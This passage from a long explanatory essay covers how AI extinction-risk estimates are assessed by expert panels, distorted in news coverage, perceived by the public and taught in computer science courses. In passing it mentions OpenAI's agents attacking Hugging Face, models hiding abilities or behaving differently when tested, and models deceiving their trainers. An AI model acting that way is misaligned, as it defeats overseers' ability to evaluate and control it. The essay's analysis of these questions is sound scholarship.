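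In September the panel published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". These are essentially the same three conditions as in the International AI Safety Report. The press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), applies the term "loss of control" to any autonomous AI system that people can't reliably steer, limit or halt. Unlike the report's definition, this one does not require that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible.

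The attack fits this broader definition much better than the February one. Readers comparing the two texts could conclude that experts have become far more worried, when part of the change is in the definition. The brief neither predicts severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

Agreement between the two bodies is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected panels, because Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and both review much of the same research. An error in that research, or in his judgment of it, could appear in both bodies' reports.

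### Agreeing on what to study

In April 2025 more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries met at a conference in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) began as a draft based on the International AI Safety Report and on research plans from companies and government bodies. The organisers revised the draft several times after written comments and in-person discussions.

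The participants didn't need to agree on how likely a catastrophe is. A researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 40% may both want a reliable way to find out whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test, the first because they expect reassuring results and the second because they hope to discover a danger in time.

The organisers also tried to include the topics that participants suggested. Adding topics can increase support for a research agenda, unlike an open letter, whose organisers often gain support by removing claims. But a long list gives little guidance on what to do first. Two governments could both endorse it and then fund entirely different projects. It also doesn't settle whether companies should wait for the results before building more powerful systems.

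An agenda like this can still bring together people whose governments disagree. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) had contributors from Shanghai AI Lab, the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, India's IT ministry, the EU AI Office and the AI safety or security institutes of Britain, Japan and South Korea. Six months earlier, the United States and China had cast opposing votes on the UN panel.

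### What carries over from climate science

The UK government said that the principles behind the International AI Safety Report drew on best practice at bodies such as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC authors also review existing research and revise their drafts after outside comments. But governments have far more power over the IPCC's most widely read texts, the Summaries for Policymakers, than over the AI report. Their delegates go through each summary line by line and approve it by consensus, while scientists check that the wording still fits the evidence.

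A government that has approved every sentence of a summary can't easily dismiss it afterwards. But this process also lets one delegation hold out for weaker wording, and the whole assessment takes years. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a compromise in which an advisory council would aim for consensus but could approve the report or change its wording by a two-thirds majority. The proposal also provided for notes of dissent, which would suit AI well because they let a panel publish on time without hiding disagreement.

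The IPCC gives fixed meanings to the words it uses for probability. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" at least 90%. A separate confidence scale, from very low to very high, reflects the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. AI panels could adopt the confidence scale straight away. They might report high confidence that some models can recognise when they are being tested, and low confidence that misbehaviour in a laboratory predicts what future systems will do. The probability terms are harder to adopt, because if a panel called loss of control "unlikely", the word would look like a measurement but would still rest on its members' opinions.

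Climate scientists can also rely on many decades of temperature records. AI researchers rely mostly on tests, which can mislead in ways Bengio and colleagues describe. Developers may have trained a model on the test questions, and some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Success on a test may also not carry over to real work. In one study the report cites, experienced programmers believed that AI was making them faster when it had slowed them down by 19%. A panel's procedures can't make up for missing measurements, but the panel can identify which ones are missing, as the 2026 edition does at the end of its sections.

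The evidence also goes out of date much faster. Writing for the first edition ended on December 5, 2024. Before the report came out in January 2025, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio and many other experts had thought out of reach. He added a note asking readers to bear in mind that AI had improved since the report was written.

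The second edition used research published before December 2025. It reported that AI agents succeeded 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 30 minutes, and that the length of task they could complete at that rate was doubling about every seven months. At that pace, agents would take about a year and a half to reach three-hour tasks. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview passed three hours in May 2026, little more than five months after the cutoff.

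AI panels can't copy the IPCC's timetable or line-by-line approval, because a full IPCC assessment usually takes five to seven years, but they can adopt its use of named authors, published rules and outside review. If they also published reviewers' comments with the authors' replies, as the IPCC does, readers could see what changes AI companies had asked for.

Shorter publications help keep the panels' assessments current. Between the two editions, Bengio's team published two key updates to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), one on capabilities in October 2025 and one on safeguards in November. The UN panel's September brief came out about two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. But publishing quickly leaves less time for checking. The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" so that world leaders would have it when they met in New York.

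## How expert opinion reaches the public

Few people read survey papers or assessment reports. Most learn what AI experts think from headlines or broadcasts, after several people have shortened the original. These shortened versions usually keep the numbers but often leave out the explanation of what the numbers measure.

### From the survey question to "kills us all"

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked one group of 1,321 researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or an equally lasting and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates from the same data that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

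In its own summary, AI Impacts gave the median estimate for "human extinction or similar" as "5% or more", and reported that between a third and a half of respondents gave at least 10%. This wording is fair, because "or more" covers the other versions of the question, one of which had a median of 10%. But few readers would guess that "similar" can mean that people are alive but permanently powerless.

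Scientific American noted that the headlines of January 2024 were all similar. New Scientist's, quoted in Case Western Reserve University's *Inamori International Center for Ethics and Excellence's Émile Torres weighs in* (2024), was "There's a 5% chance of AI causing humans to go extinct, say scientists". It left out disempowerment, which the survey question had also covered. If a respondent gave extinction a 1% chance and permanent disempowerment 4%, and so answered 5%, the headline would make her estimate of extinction five times too high. It also left out the word "median", so the middle of a very wide range looked like a figure that scientists had agreed on.

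Other outlets changed the number's meaning differently. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There's a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* opens by giving 5% as the chance that AI will "become uncontrollable and wipe out humanity", but a different question covered loss of control, and its median was 10%. Gizmodo also understated a result by reporting that about half of the optimistic researchers gave extinction a "non-zero possibility", when they had given at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

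FOX 9's *AI brings at least a 5% chance of human extinction* (2024) reported on a survey in which almost 58% of respondents put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% or higher. The headline includes "at least", but the text says they "said there's a 5% chance", so a reader would think that most of them had chosen the same number.

The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) makes the risk conditional on AI becoming smarter than humans. The three extinction questions had no such condition, though the general question about "extremely bad" outcomes did assume high-level machine intelligence. Anyone who doubts that superintelligence will ever exist would normally give a higher probability of extinction with the condition than without it.

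IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", although the mean was more than three times as high. The same article quotes an error by the survey team, who wrote that up to 51.4% of respondents gave "a greater than 10 percent chance". The median for the full group of respondents was 10%, so the 51.4% must include people who answered exactly 10%.

The median on the general extinction question rose to 10% in AI Impacts' 2024 round. In November 2026 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute appeared on TVW, Washington state's public affairs channel. He described the median view of the researchers in AI Impacts' survey as "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all".

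Scher was more careful than many of the headline writers, since he called the figure a median and made clear that it was approximate. He didn't say which round of the survey he meant, but his number fits the latest one. Like the New Scientist headline, he spoke of death rather than disempowerment, and viewers weren't told how widely the answers varied or that they were almost two years old. He also added the condition "if we keep building it", which the survey question didn't include. Some respondents may have given a low number because they expected governments to step in before the danger became serious.

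### How two posts spread in September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning. He wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads one of Anthropic's safety research teams, supported him and put the chance that AI would kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

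Coxon's sentence is a claim about expert consensus, but it gives no probability, and "could" is consistent with both 0.1% and 90%. He also did not think that all his former colleagues took the danger equally seriously. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

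The BBC, the Guardian and Axios covered the story within days. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that politicians and the singer Sheryl Crow reacted with alarm. Some of the coverage was exact, such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026), whose headline attributes the estimate to one person and keeps the words "more than".

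The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) combines the number from Hubinger's post with the earlier deadline from Coxon's. It attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and applies it to "this decade". Hubinger's estimate covered ten years, so applying it to the three or four years left in the 2020s more than doubles the risk per year. The article's main text gives the correct period, but many people read only the summary.

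Reporting also changed the outcome being described. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported support from Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The title refers to extinction, but Christiano's quoted words describe a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". He may well think that loss of control would lead to extinction, but he doesn't say so in the quotation or give a numerical probability.

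Some coverage of Geoffrey Hinton's comments left out his main qualification. When BBC Newsnight asked him about a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, he answered that it "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" and added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." International Business Times printed both remarks, but NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". He had accepted a number already in the news, so his answer is weak evidence that a second expert had reached it independently.

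### The many meanings of 10%

After citing Hinton's figure, NDTV reported that more than 270 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues saw a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. But the panel had rated 24 risks separately, and the average probability was above 10% for 18 of them. NDTV presented that threshold as a single estimate for AI as a whole.

By late 2026 a reader could have met the same figure in at least four senses.

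| Figure | Who gave it | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% | Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | The next ten years |
| 10% | The median AI researcher in AI Impacts' 2024 survey | Extinction or disempowerment | No limit |
| More than 10% for each of 18 risks | Average of specialists on the Delphi panel | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | 2025 to 2030 |
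| 10% | The median of 241 AI language models | Extinction or disempowerment | No limit |

These figures don't confirm one another. Even if the Delphi panel is right about a 10% chance of $100 billion in losses, extinction could still be extremely unlikely.

The last row comes from Kauk, who asked models from 33 developers AI Impacts' question, word for word. He ran each model five times and averaged its answers. The middle 90% of the models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the researchers. The standard deviation of the researchers' answers was five times as large. Averaging five runs hides some of the variation in each model's answers, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

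The models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources in 18% of their explanations. Kauk doubts that the answers are independent judgments, and suggests they reflect an average of what people have written, modified by how developers train the models to respond. Someone who asks several chatbots for a second opinion may therefore get the same published figures each time, without learning how much experts disagree. The models released after early March 2026 agreed with each other even more closely than the older ones did. Kauk used a single English prompt, so different wording might produce a different number, as it does with people.

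### One person's number or everyone's

A named expert offers things that a survey can't. Hubinger works on the safety of Anthropic's models, so he has probably seen results that most conference authors haven't. Readers can ask for his reasons and take account of who employs him, but they can't learn from him how many other experts agree.

In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 1,489 people answered one of the extinction questions, and 26% of them, nearly 390 researchers, put the probability at 25% or higher. About a quarter of respondents put it at 1% or lower. Either group is large enough that a reporter could publish months of accurate interviews with its members alone. In practice the worried group gets more attention, because its members sometimes resign publicly to warn about the risk, while researchers who expect things to go well have no similar reason to resign.

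A few journalists looked for a wider sample. During the same weeks, Bloomberg turned to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel for an article on whether AI will kill us all. In Insider.gr's summary, the best answer was that nobody knows, and the second best was "probably not", though the odds are still worryingly high. The panel's median expert had given a 2% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's estimate is at least five times as high, for a worse outcome in less than half the time. Readers who saw only his estimate could not have known that it was unusual.

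Scripps News quotes a more basic objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, who argues that it must be possible to prove or disprove a scientific claim. Hubinger's probability, like any single probability, can't be tested that way, but people can examine his reasons for it. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, examined the reasoning behind one proposed route to extinction, an engineered virus. He compared making such a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, because a mistake in the order, the temperature or a single piece ruins the result. People can check his argument against laboratory experience, so it is more useful in a news report than another percentage.

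### Does a wide spread tell the public anything?

Reporting the whole distribution creates a different problem, because non-experts may not know what to do with it. Richard Hanania, who writes a political newsletter, noted that the answers in the 2024 results were 1%, 10% and 25% at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and went as high as 100%. He argues that laypeople can usually trust an expert consensus, but that all they can learn from these numbers is that the field can't agree on anything.

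One reply to his essay is that chances of 2% and 17% justify very similar policies, aimed at reducing the risk by a few orders of magnitude. This argument is convincing for cheap measures, such as funding research that might lower the risk.

The reply is weaker for measures with large downsides. Suppose a long halt in AI development would cut the risk in half, but also delay medical treatments and cost a lot of money. Someone who puts the risk at 17% would expect the halt to remove 8.5 percentage points, while someone who puts it at 2% would expect it to remove one. Both could be reasonable and still vote differently on the halt, while agreeing about the research budget. The reply also doesn't apply to people who answered zero, or who think the true number is one in a million.

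Another commenter on the essay points out that some forecasters may give low risk estimates because they expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. A politician who cites their 1% as proof that no rules are necessary would be arguing against the rules that the estimate assumes. Survey teams could avoid this problem by asking for two estimates, one with strong regulation and one without.

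Hanania is right that a layperson can't tell from the distribution which number to believe, but it does show that AI researchers as a group neither expect catastrophe nor have ruled it out. His "anything" is also too strong, since 72% of the same respondents wanted more research on AI safety.

### What the public already thinks

News reports about expert fears reach a public that is more pessimistic about AI than the experts on several measures. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, according to Portfolio. Some of the other 83% of adults will have expected mixed effects rather than harm, or been unsure. The question was also about AI's overall effect, so an expert could answer positively and still give catastrophe a 10% chance.

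Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, found a similar gap with a more detailed method. They asked 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public to each rate 15 of 71 short descriptions of things AI might do. The experts thought the developments more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the public did. The two groups' ratings were similar for AI in medical diagnosis and in crime, but differed more for AI that decides court cases or makes political decisions. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when they judged whether a development was good or bad overall. This suggests that giving the public the experts' facts wouldn't fully close the gap, because part of it comes from how much each group minds a risk.

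SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, in which 53% said AI was "somewhat" or "very" likely to destroy humanity and 63% said the same about AI escaping human control. Most Americans were therefore already telling pollsters they were worried almost a year before Coxon resigned. These answers are hard to compare with the researchers' median of 10%, because nobody knows what probability people mean by "somewhat likely". They may also not reflect a settled belief, since 85% of the respondents who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful, and people who truly expected AI to kill them might behave differently.

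### Can an event or a headline change people's minds?

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of people at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for about 13 minutes that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then talked with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey questions before and after the event.

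Participants twice estimated the probability of extinction or disempowerment by choosing one of seven ranges. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, or from 50% to 70% if each range counts as its midpoint. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, which gives a better idea of the size of the change. Most people (61%) chose the same range both times, while 29 people moved up and six moved down.

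| How much people had heard of the argument before | Number | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| "Expert level", by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing. The pattern suggests that the talk mostly changed newcomers' views, but the expert row is based on two people.

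The study had no control group. This matters less in a study that lasts about an hour than in one that lasts a year, since the news is unlikely to have changed in between, but it leaves unclear why people changed their answers. They may have found the argument convincing, or they may have felt that a higher answer was expected of them after a talk by the man whose book they had come to hear about. A comparison group that heard an equally good speaker argue the opposite would help to separate these explanations. Nobody asked the audience again later, so the change may have worn off within days. The speaker and the moderator also wrote the paper.

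The audience wasn't representative of the public either. People chose to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% of them agreed before the talk that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In a 2023 YouGov poll with the same wording, 70% of American voters agreed, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. Kestin and Soares also told their audience to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which AI Impacts had not done, so the 50% and the researchers' 5% aren't directly comparable.

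Many critics of extinction warnings worry that such warnings distract people from AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three online experiments, they randomly assigned 10,800 participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about present harms, which remained the greater concern throughout.

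This is good evidence against the idea that one worry displaces another in a reader's mind, at least right after reading. But it doesn't fully answer the critics' complaint, because newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. Extinction could still displace discrimination or fraud from the agenda even if every voter still cares about all three.

### Consensus messaging and the missing 97%

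*Consensus messaging* means telling the public what share of experts agree on a claim, to inform or change public belief. Climate campaigners have used it more than anyone. Their best-known figure comes from Cook and colleagues (2013), who classified the abstracts of almost 12,000 papers on climate change. About a third of the abstracts took a position on whether humans are causing global warming, and 97% of those agreed that humans are.

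The case for publicising the figure is that many people think climate scientists are far more divided than they are. Van der Linden and colleagues (2015) call perceived agreement a "gateway belief". They argue that learning how many scientists agree makes a person more certain that warming is real and caused by humans, then more worried, and finally more willing to support action. In their experiment with about 1,100 Americans, people who read a consensus message raised their estimates of scientific agreement, and their certainty, worry and support for action also rose.

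The legal scholar Dan Kahan objects that people judge messages about the scientific consensus on climate change according to their political loyalties, and that years of publicity for the consensus left Americans as divided as before. A later experiment by Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries, partly supports each side. Telling people about the consensus clearly improved their estimates of how many scientists agree, but it raised belief in climate change and worry about it only slightly, and did not directly increase support for public action. Adding that scientists also agree climate change is a crisis made no further difference.

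Consensus messaging is quite good at correcting mistaken beliefs about what experts think, but poor at changing what people want governments to do. Whether it works for AI depends first on whether AI experts have reached a consensus.

A consensus figure like 97% makes sense only for a claim that each expert accepts or rejects, such as "Humans are causing global warming", which scientists can compare with measurements. Experts give a range of probabilities for extinction, so someone else has to choose the threshold for counting them. In the 2024 data, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 74% gave less than 25%. One campaigner could use these answers to announce that most AI researchers see a serious risk of catastrophe, and another could use them to announce that three in four think catastrophe unlikely. Either could reach a higher percentage by moving the threshold,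 for example by counting everyone who answered above zero.

The closest thing to a consensus is the 72% who want more safety research. This is a majority opinion about spending, not a finding about the world. An opponent could fairly reply that most scientists would like more research in their own field.

Climate campaigners can expect an accurate message about expert opinion to raise concern, because people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. With AI, an accurate message might lower concern. Someone who thinks it "very likely" that AI will destroy humanity has reason to worry less after learning that the median researcher put the chance at 10%, though someone who had never taken the idea seriously has reason to worry more.

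The climate experiments don't show which effect would be larger. To find out, researchers could randomly assign people to see only the median, the median and the spread, the share of experts above a threshold, or nothing. They would then ask everyone how much they think experts agree, how likely they think a catastrophe is, and which policies they support. Comparing the first two groups would be most useful to journalists. If people who saw the spread understood expert opinion better without losing trust in it, editors would have little reason to leave the spread out.

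### What an accurate report needs

A journalist with room for one paragraph has to decide what to keep. The mistakes in the coverage of AI Impacts' surveys suggest the following list:

- who answered, how the organisers found them and what share replied
- when they answered
- the outcome in full, including disempowerment, with any deadline or condition
- which summary the number is, such as a median
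- how far apart the answers were
- that the answers are judgments and not measurements

For the 2024 survey, the result might read like this:

In December 2024 the research project AI Impacts emailed nearly 20,000 addresses for people who had published at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About one in ten replied. They were asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, with no time limit. The median estimate was 10%, but about a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and about a quarter said 25% or more. Most wanted more research on AI safety, but they were evenly split on whether AI should advance faster or more slowly. The estimates are personal judgments about something that has never happened, and the survey probably included too few researchers from the leading AI companies.

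Most readers will still see only the headline. The headline "Median AI researcher in 2024 survey saw 10% risk of extinction or lasting human disempowerment" would be two words longer than New Scientist's, and it would keep the outcome, the date and the kind of average.

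## How the question is taught in computer science courses

The main computer science curriculum guidelines leave superintelligence out of their chapter on AI, so what students learn about it depends largely on who teaches them. A university course has room to explain what superintelligence means, why experts disagree about it, how surveys of experts work and how to read their forecasts.

### Required and optional topics

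Kumar, Raj and colleagues (2024) wrote the current guidelines, *Computer Science Curricula 2023*, for the AAAI, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society. The guidelines divide topics into three levels (ACM, *Introduction to Knowledge Model*, 2024). Every computer science graduate must know the "CS Core" topics. "KA Core" (knowledge area core) topics are for students who study an area in more depth, and "non-core" topics are optional.

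| Level | Topics closest to AI risk |
|---|---|
| CS Core | Ethics, fairness, privacy and human oversight of AI; bias and unintended consequences in machine learning; effects of AI applications on people's safety; whether a product should be built at all |
| KA Core | "Growth and control" of AI; testing and independent certification of AI systems; deepfakes; whistleblowing |
| Non-core | Philosophical issues; autonomous weapons; human control of robots |

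ACM's chapter *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* doesn't mention superintelligence, existential risk or alignment. A lecturer can cover every required topic without mentioning superintelligence. "Human oversight", for example, could mean a bank employee checking an algorithm's loan decisions.

The chapter also leaves little time for them. It requires 12 hours on AI, including three on applications and societal impact. In those three, students must study at least one application, get an overview of generative models such as ChatGPT, and cover six societal topics. If the three parts get equal time, each societal topic gets ten minutes.

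This isn't because the societies neglect ethics. ACM (2024) doubled the recommended hours for society, ethics and the profession from 16 to 32, and 18 of those are for every student. The required AI topics also include reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and agents that pursue goals. A lecturer could therefore discuss the agent that learned to go to a coin's usual location instead of to the coin, without teaching much new technical background.

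In October 2023 the AI committee emailed AAAI members for comments on a draft. ACM's *Gamma Version Revision Report* (2023) lists the main replies. Several people wanted more on ethics, and the committee raised the required hours for applications and societal impact from two to three. One critic thought the draft looked 20 years old because it had too little deep learning, and others defended an older technique called constraint satisfaction. In the listed comments, no one asked for material on long-term risk.

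In the same month, AI Impacts was surveying researchers who had published at leading conferences, including the AAAI's, and their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or disempowerment was 5%. The people who commented on the draft may have held different views from those surveyed, or they may have considered the risk real without thinking that every undergraduate needs to study it.

CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) proposes requiring degrees with "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in their names to cover "secure, ethical, and responsible AI". CSAB, which helps write accreditation criteria for computing degrees, scheduled the vote for November 6, 2026, and the rule would take effect in autumn 2027. The proposal doesn't define the phrase, so a course on data security and biased algorithms would probably satisfy the requirement.

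### The standard textbook

Students are more likely to meet the subject in *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, the standard undergraduate textbook. Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes its warning that superintelligence "might mean the end of the human race". Russell and Norvig write that any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but with superintelligence "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself". They add that well-meaning designers can overlook a bug until it causes a catastrophe.

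Norvig was on the committee that wrote the AI chapter of the guidelines, so the committee presumably knew the argument and still left it out.

These passages explain how a catastrophe could happen, but they don't cover how likely it is or how many AI researchers agree. Russell is a prominent participant in the dispute, so a lecturer who assigns the passages should add a critic's reply and some survey results.

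How much space a textbook gives the subject also matters. *Ethical Considerations in Artificial Intelligence Courses* (2017) describes the third edition as giving a brief overview of ethics and risks in Section 26.3. A lecturer who runs out of time could easily skip a short section that late in the book.

### What researchers have counted

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many computer science courses cover superintelligence or the risk of extinction from AI. Researchers who study courses have mostly counted other things.

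*Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) provides the closest available national data. It maps 73 AI majors and 89 AI minors offered by American computer science departments. These numbers don't measure how widely superintelligence is taught, because an AI degree may leave it out, while students on an ordinary computer science degree may hear about it in a machine learning lecture.

*Bridging Technical AI, Societal Impacts, and Workforce Competencies in AI Education* (2026) checks whether 16 courses connect harms to the technical features that cause them. A similar check would be useful for AI safety courses, because a course that warns about loss of control without explaining how training can go wrong gives students little to evaluate.

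Using a language model to count topics in syllabi would save time, but it can introduce errors. In *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* (2025), researchers used one to analyse syllabi and checked its counts by hand. At one point it reported more syllabi than they had given it. Even an accurate count would show only what teachers planned to cover. *Mapping the Emerging Curriculum for AI-Assisted Software Engineering via Syllabus Analysis* (2026) warns that course documents can't show how instructors taught or how much students learned.

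### Three courses compared

Columbia University's *Teaching Future Engineers to Question AI* describes a summer class at the university on ethical and responsible AI, where several of the 32 students asked whether AI could harm humanity or escape control. Ansaf Salleb-Aouissi, who teaches the course, replied, "We don't need to worry about some future superintelligence to see AI causing harm." She then turned to biased hiring systems, discriminatory lending and facial recognition that fails for people with darker skin.

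Her sentence is true, but it doesn't answer the students' question, because present harms are no evidence against future ones. Salleb-Aouissi does teach another dispute in detail. She asks whether an employer should hire men and women at equal rates or treat similar individuals alike, and students discover that the two aims can conflict. She wants them to learn that fairness is contested. A lecturer could teach the dispute over superintelligence in the same way.

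By contrast, the University of Hong Kong states as fact in its description of *CCAI9003 Artificial Intelligence* that rapid progress in AI "poses a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity". Students have 24 hours of lectures and 12 of tutorials on AI's abilities, catastrophic risk, alignment, governance and ethics. The listed outcomes include communicating effectively about the "core catastrophic risks", but not explaining why many experts doubt them.

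The HKU reading list is broader than the course description. It includes company research on AI models that deceive their trainers, but also an investigation of racial bias in software and a report by the AI Now Institute on the power of technology companies. Another reading, co-written by the course's teacher, Simon Goldstein, analyses "AI survival stories", so students presumably learn reasons why a catastrophe might not happen.

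A philosophy course in autumn 2023 combined AI safety with the social study of science and technology. Its students' majors ranged from computer science to psychology. Over 15 weeks, the course went from the basics of machine learning to superintelligence, machine consciousness, duties to future people and regulation. When the instructor posted the syllabus online, one reader noticed that nearly all the required readings shared a similar outlook, and worried that students wouldn't be able to tell claims almost everyone accepts from the instructor's own views. Another reader suggested adding texts by Yann LeCun and other critics.

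The HKU and philosophy courses spend far more time on superintelligence than computer science students are likely to. But students choose these courses, so those who take them may already be interested in or worried about the subject.

### Leave it out, teach it as settled, or teach the dispute

A lecturer with a few hours for ethics can reasonably leave out long-term AI risk and teach problems that students can measure, such as how often a hiring model rejects qualified women. Students can't check an estimate like a 10% chance of extinction. The subject's reputation may also put lecturers off. According to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), the idea of existential risk from AI first became popular as science fiction, and sensational media reports that drew on such stories deterred some academics. *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes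 an online course at the University of Texas at Austin that aims to help people tell AI science from science fiction.

But students ask anyway, as they did at Columbia, and if a lecturer avoids the question, they will get their answers from headlines and social media. Some of the material also now comes from real events, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, which students could study as they would any other software failure. Many AI researchers don't know basic safety concepts, and computer science courses that omit these concepts will produce more researchers who don't know them.

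Courses could teach AI risk as an established problem, just as civil engineering students learn how bridges collapse without first debating how likely the next one is to fall. Students would learn how AI systems acquire unintended goals and how developers try to prevent it. This approach leaves more time for technical detail, and students can use what they learn even if the risk turns out to be small.

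Engineering students can study many collapsed bridges, but nobody has observed a superintelligence. Researchers have demonstrated unintended goals in experiments with AI systems, whereas estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction range from almost 0 to almost 100 percent. A teacher who presents both risks as established makes the evidence for unintended goals seem like evidence for extinction too. Students may also hesitate to object because the teacher grades them.

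Teaching the question as an unresolved dispute best fits the state of expert opinion. AI researchers' estimates of the risk are so far apart that a teacher who presents only one group's view misrepresents the field. Students also practise skills they can use elsewhere, such as checking what a survey asked and who answered it.

The objection to equal time is that it can make a dispute look more even than it is. A teacher who gave half of a climate lecture to people who deny human-caused warming would mislead the class. The same could happen with AI if equal time went to a claim that few experts defend, such as that extinction is certain or that current systems can do no harm. Some students may also conclude that one opinion is as good as another.

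Teaching the dispute is the best choice where there is time, if the teacher sorts claims by the evidence for them. Experiments show that training can produce unintended goals. Estimates of when high-level machine intelligence will arrive depend on how the question is worded. Students can learn the main arguments about the chance of extinction and the spread of opinion on it, but no teacher can give them the correct figure. In a course with only ten minutes for the subject, a chart of researchers' answers would be more useful than a warning or a reassurance.

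### Does such teaching change students' minds?

No published study seems to have measured how a computer science course changes what students know or think about superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from the talk at Harvard, after which some of the audience gave higher estimates of the risk, and from Field's experiment with short readings, which found no clear effect.

Some teachers ask students to reflect on what they have learned. HKU gives 10% of the grade for a reflective journal. *Designing a General Education Course on the Societal Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Rollins, 2019) proposes that students finish by writing about how their views on AI have changed. Rollins wrote the plan before anyone had taken the course, so it contains no results. Graded reflections are also poor evidence of what students think, because they may write what they think the teacher wants to read.

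A better study would randomly assign sections of a large course to a unit on AI risk or a unit on another subject. Researchers would test all students before the course, after it and again six months later. They should test knowledge separately from opinion, because a course could teach students a great deal without changing their average estimate of the risk. To test knowledge, they could ask whether "a median of 10%" means that one researcher in ten expects extinction (it doesn't). To measure opinion, they could ask for each student's own estimate of the risk, which has no right answer.

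### An exercise for one class

Students can see how wording and group pressure affect a forecast by making one themselves. Suppose 36 students take part.

1. Before any discussion, the teacher randomly gives half the students a slip asking for the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. On the other slips, the word is *occupation*. Both versions tell students to ignore whether employers would actually use the machines.
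2. Everyone privately writes down a year, or "never", and one reason.
3. The teacher sorts the answers to each version, counting "never" as later than any year, and shows the class both medians and the range of the middle half.
4. For each version, a random half of the students see only these numbers. The other half also read their classmates' reasons, without names.
5. Everyone answers the same question again, without talking, and notes why they did or didn't change their answer.

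The first answers might look like this (all the results here are invented):

| Version | Students | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 18 | 2045 | 2035 to 2060 |
| Every occupation | 18 | 2070 | 2050 to 2120 |

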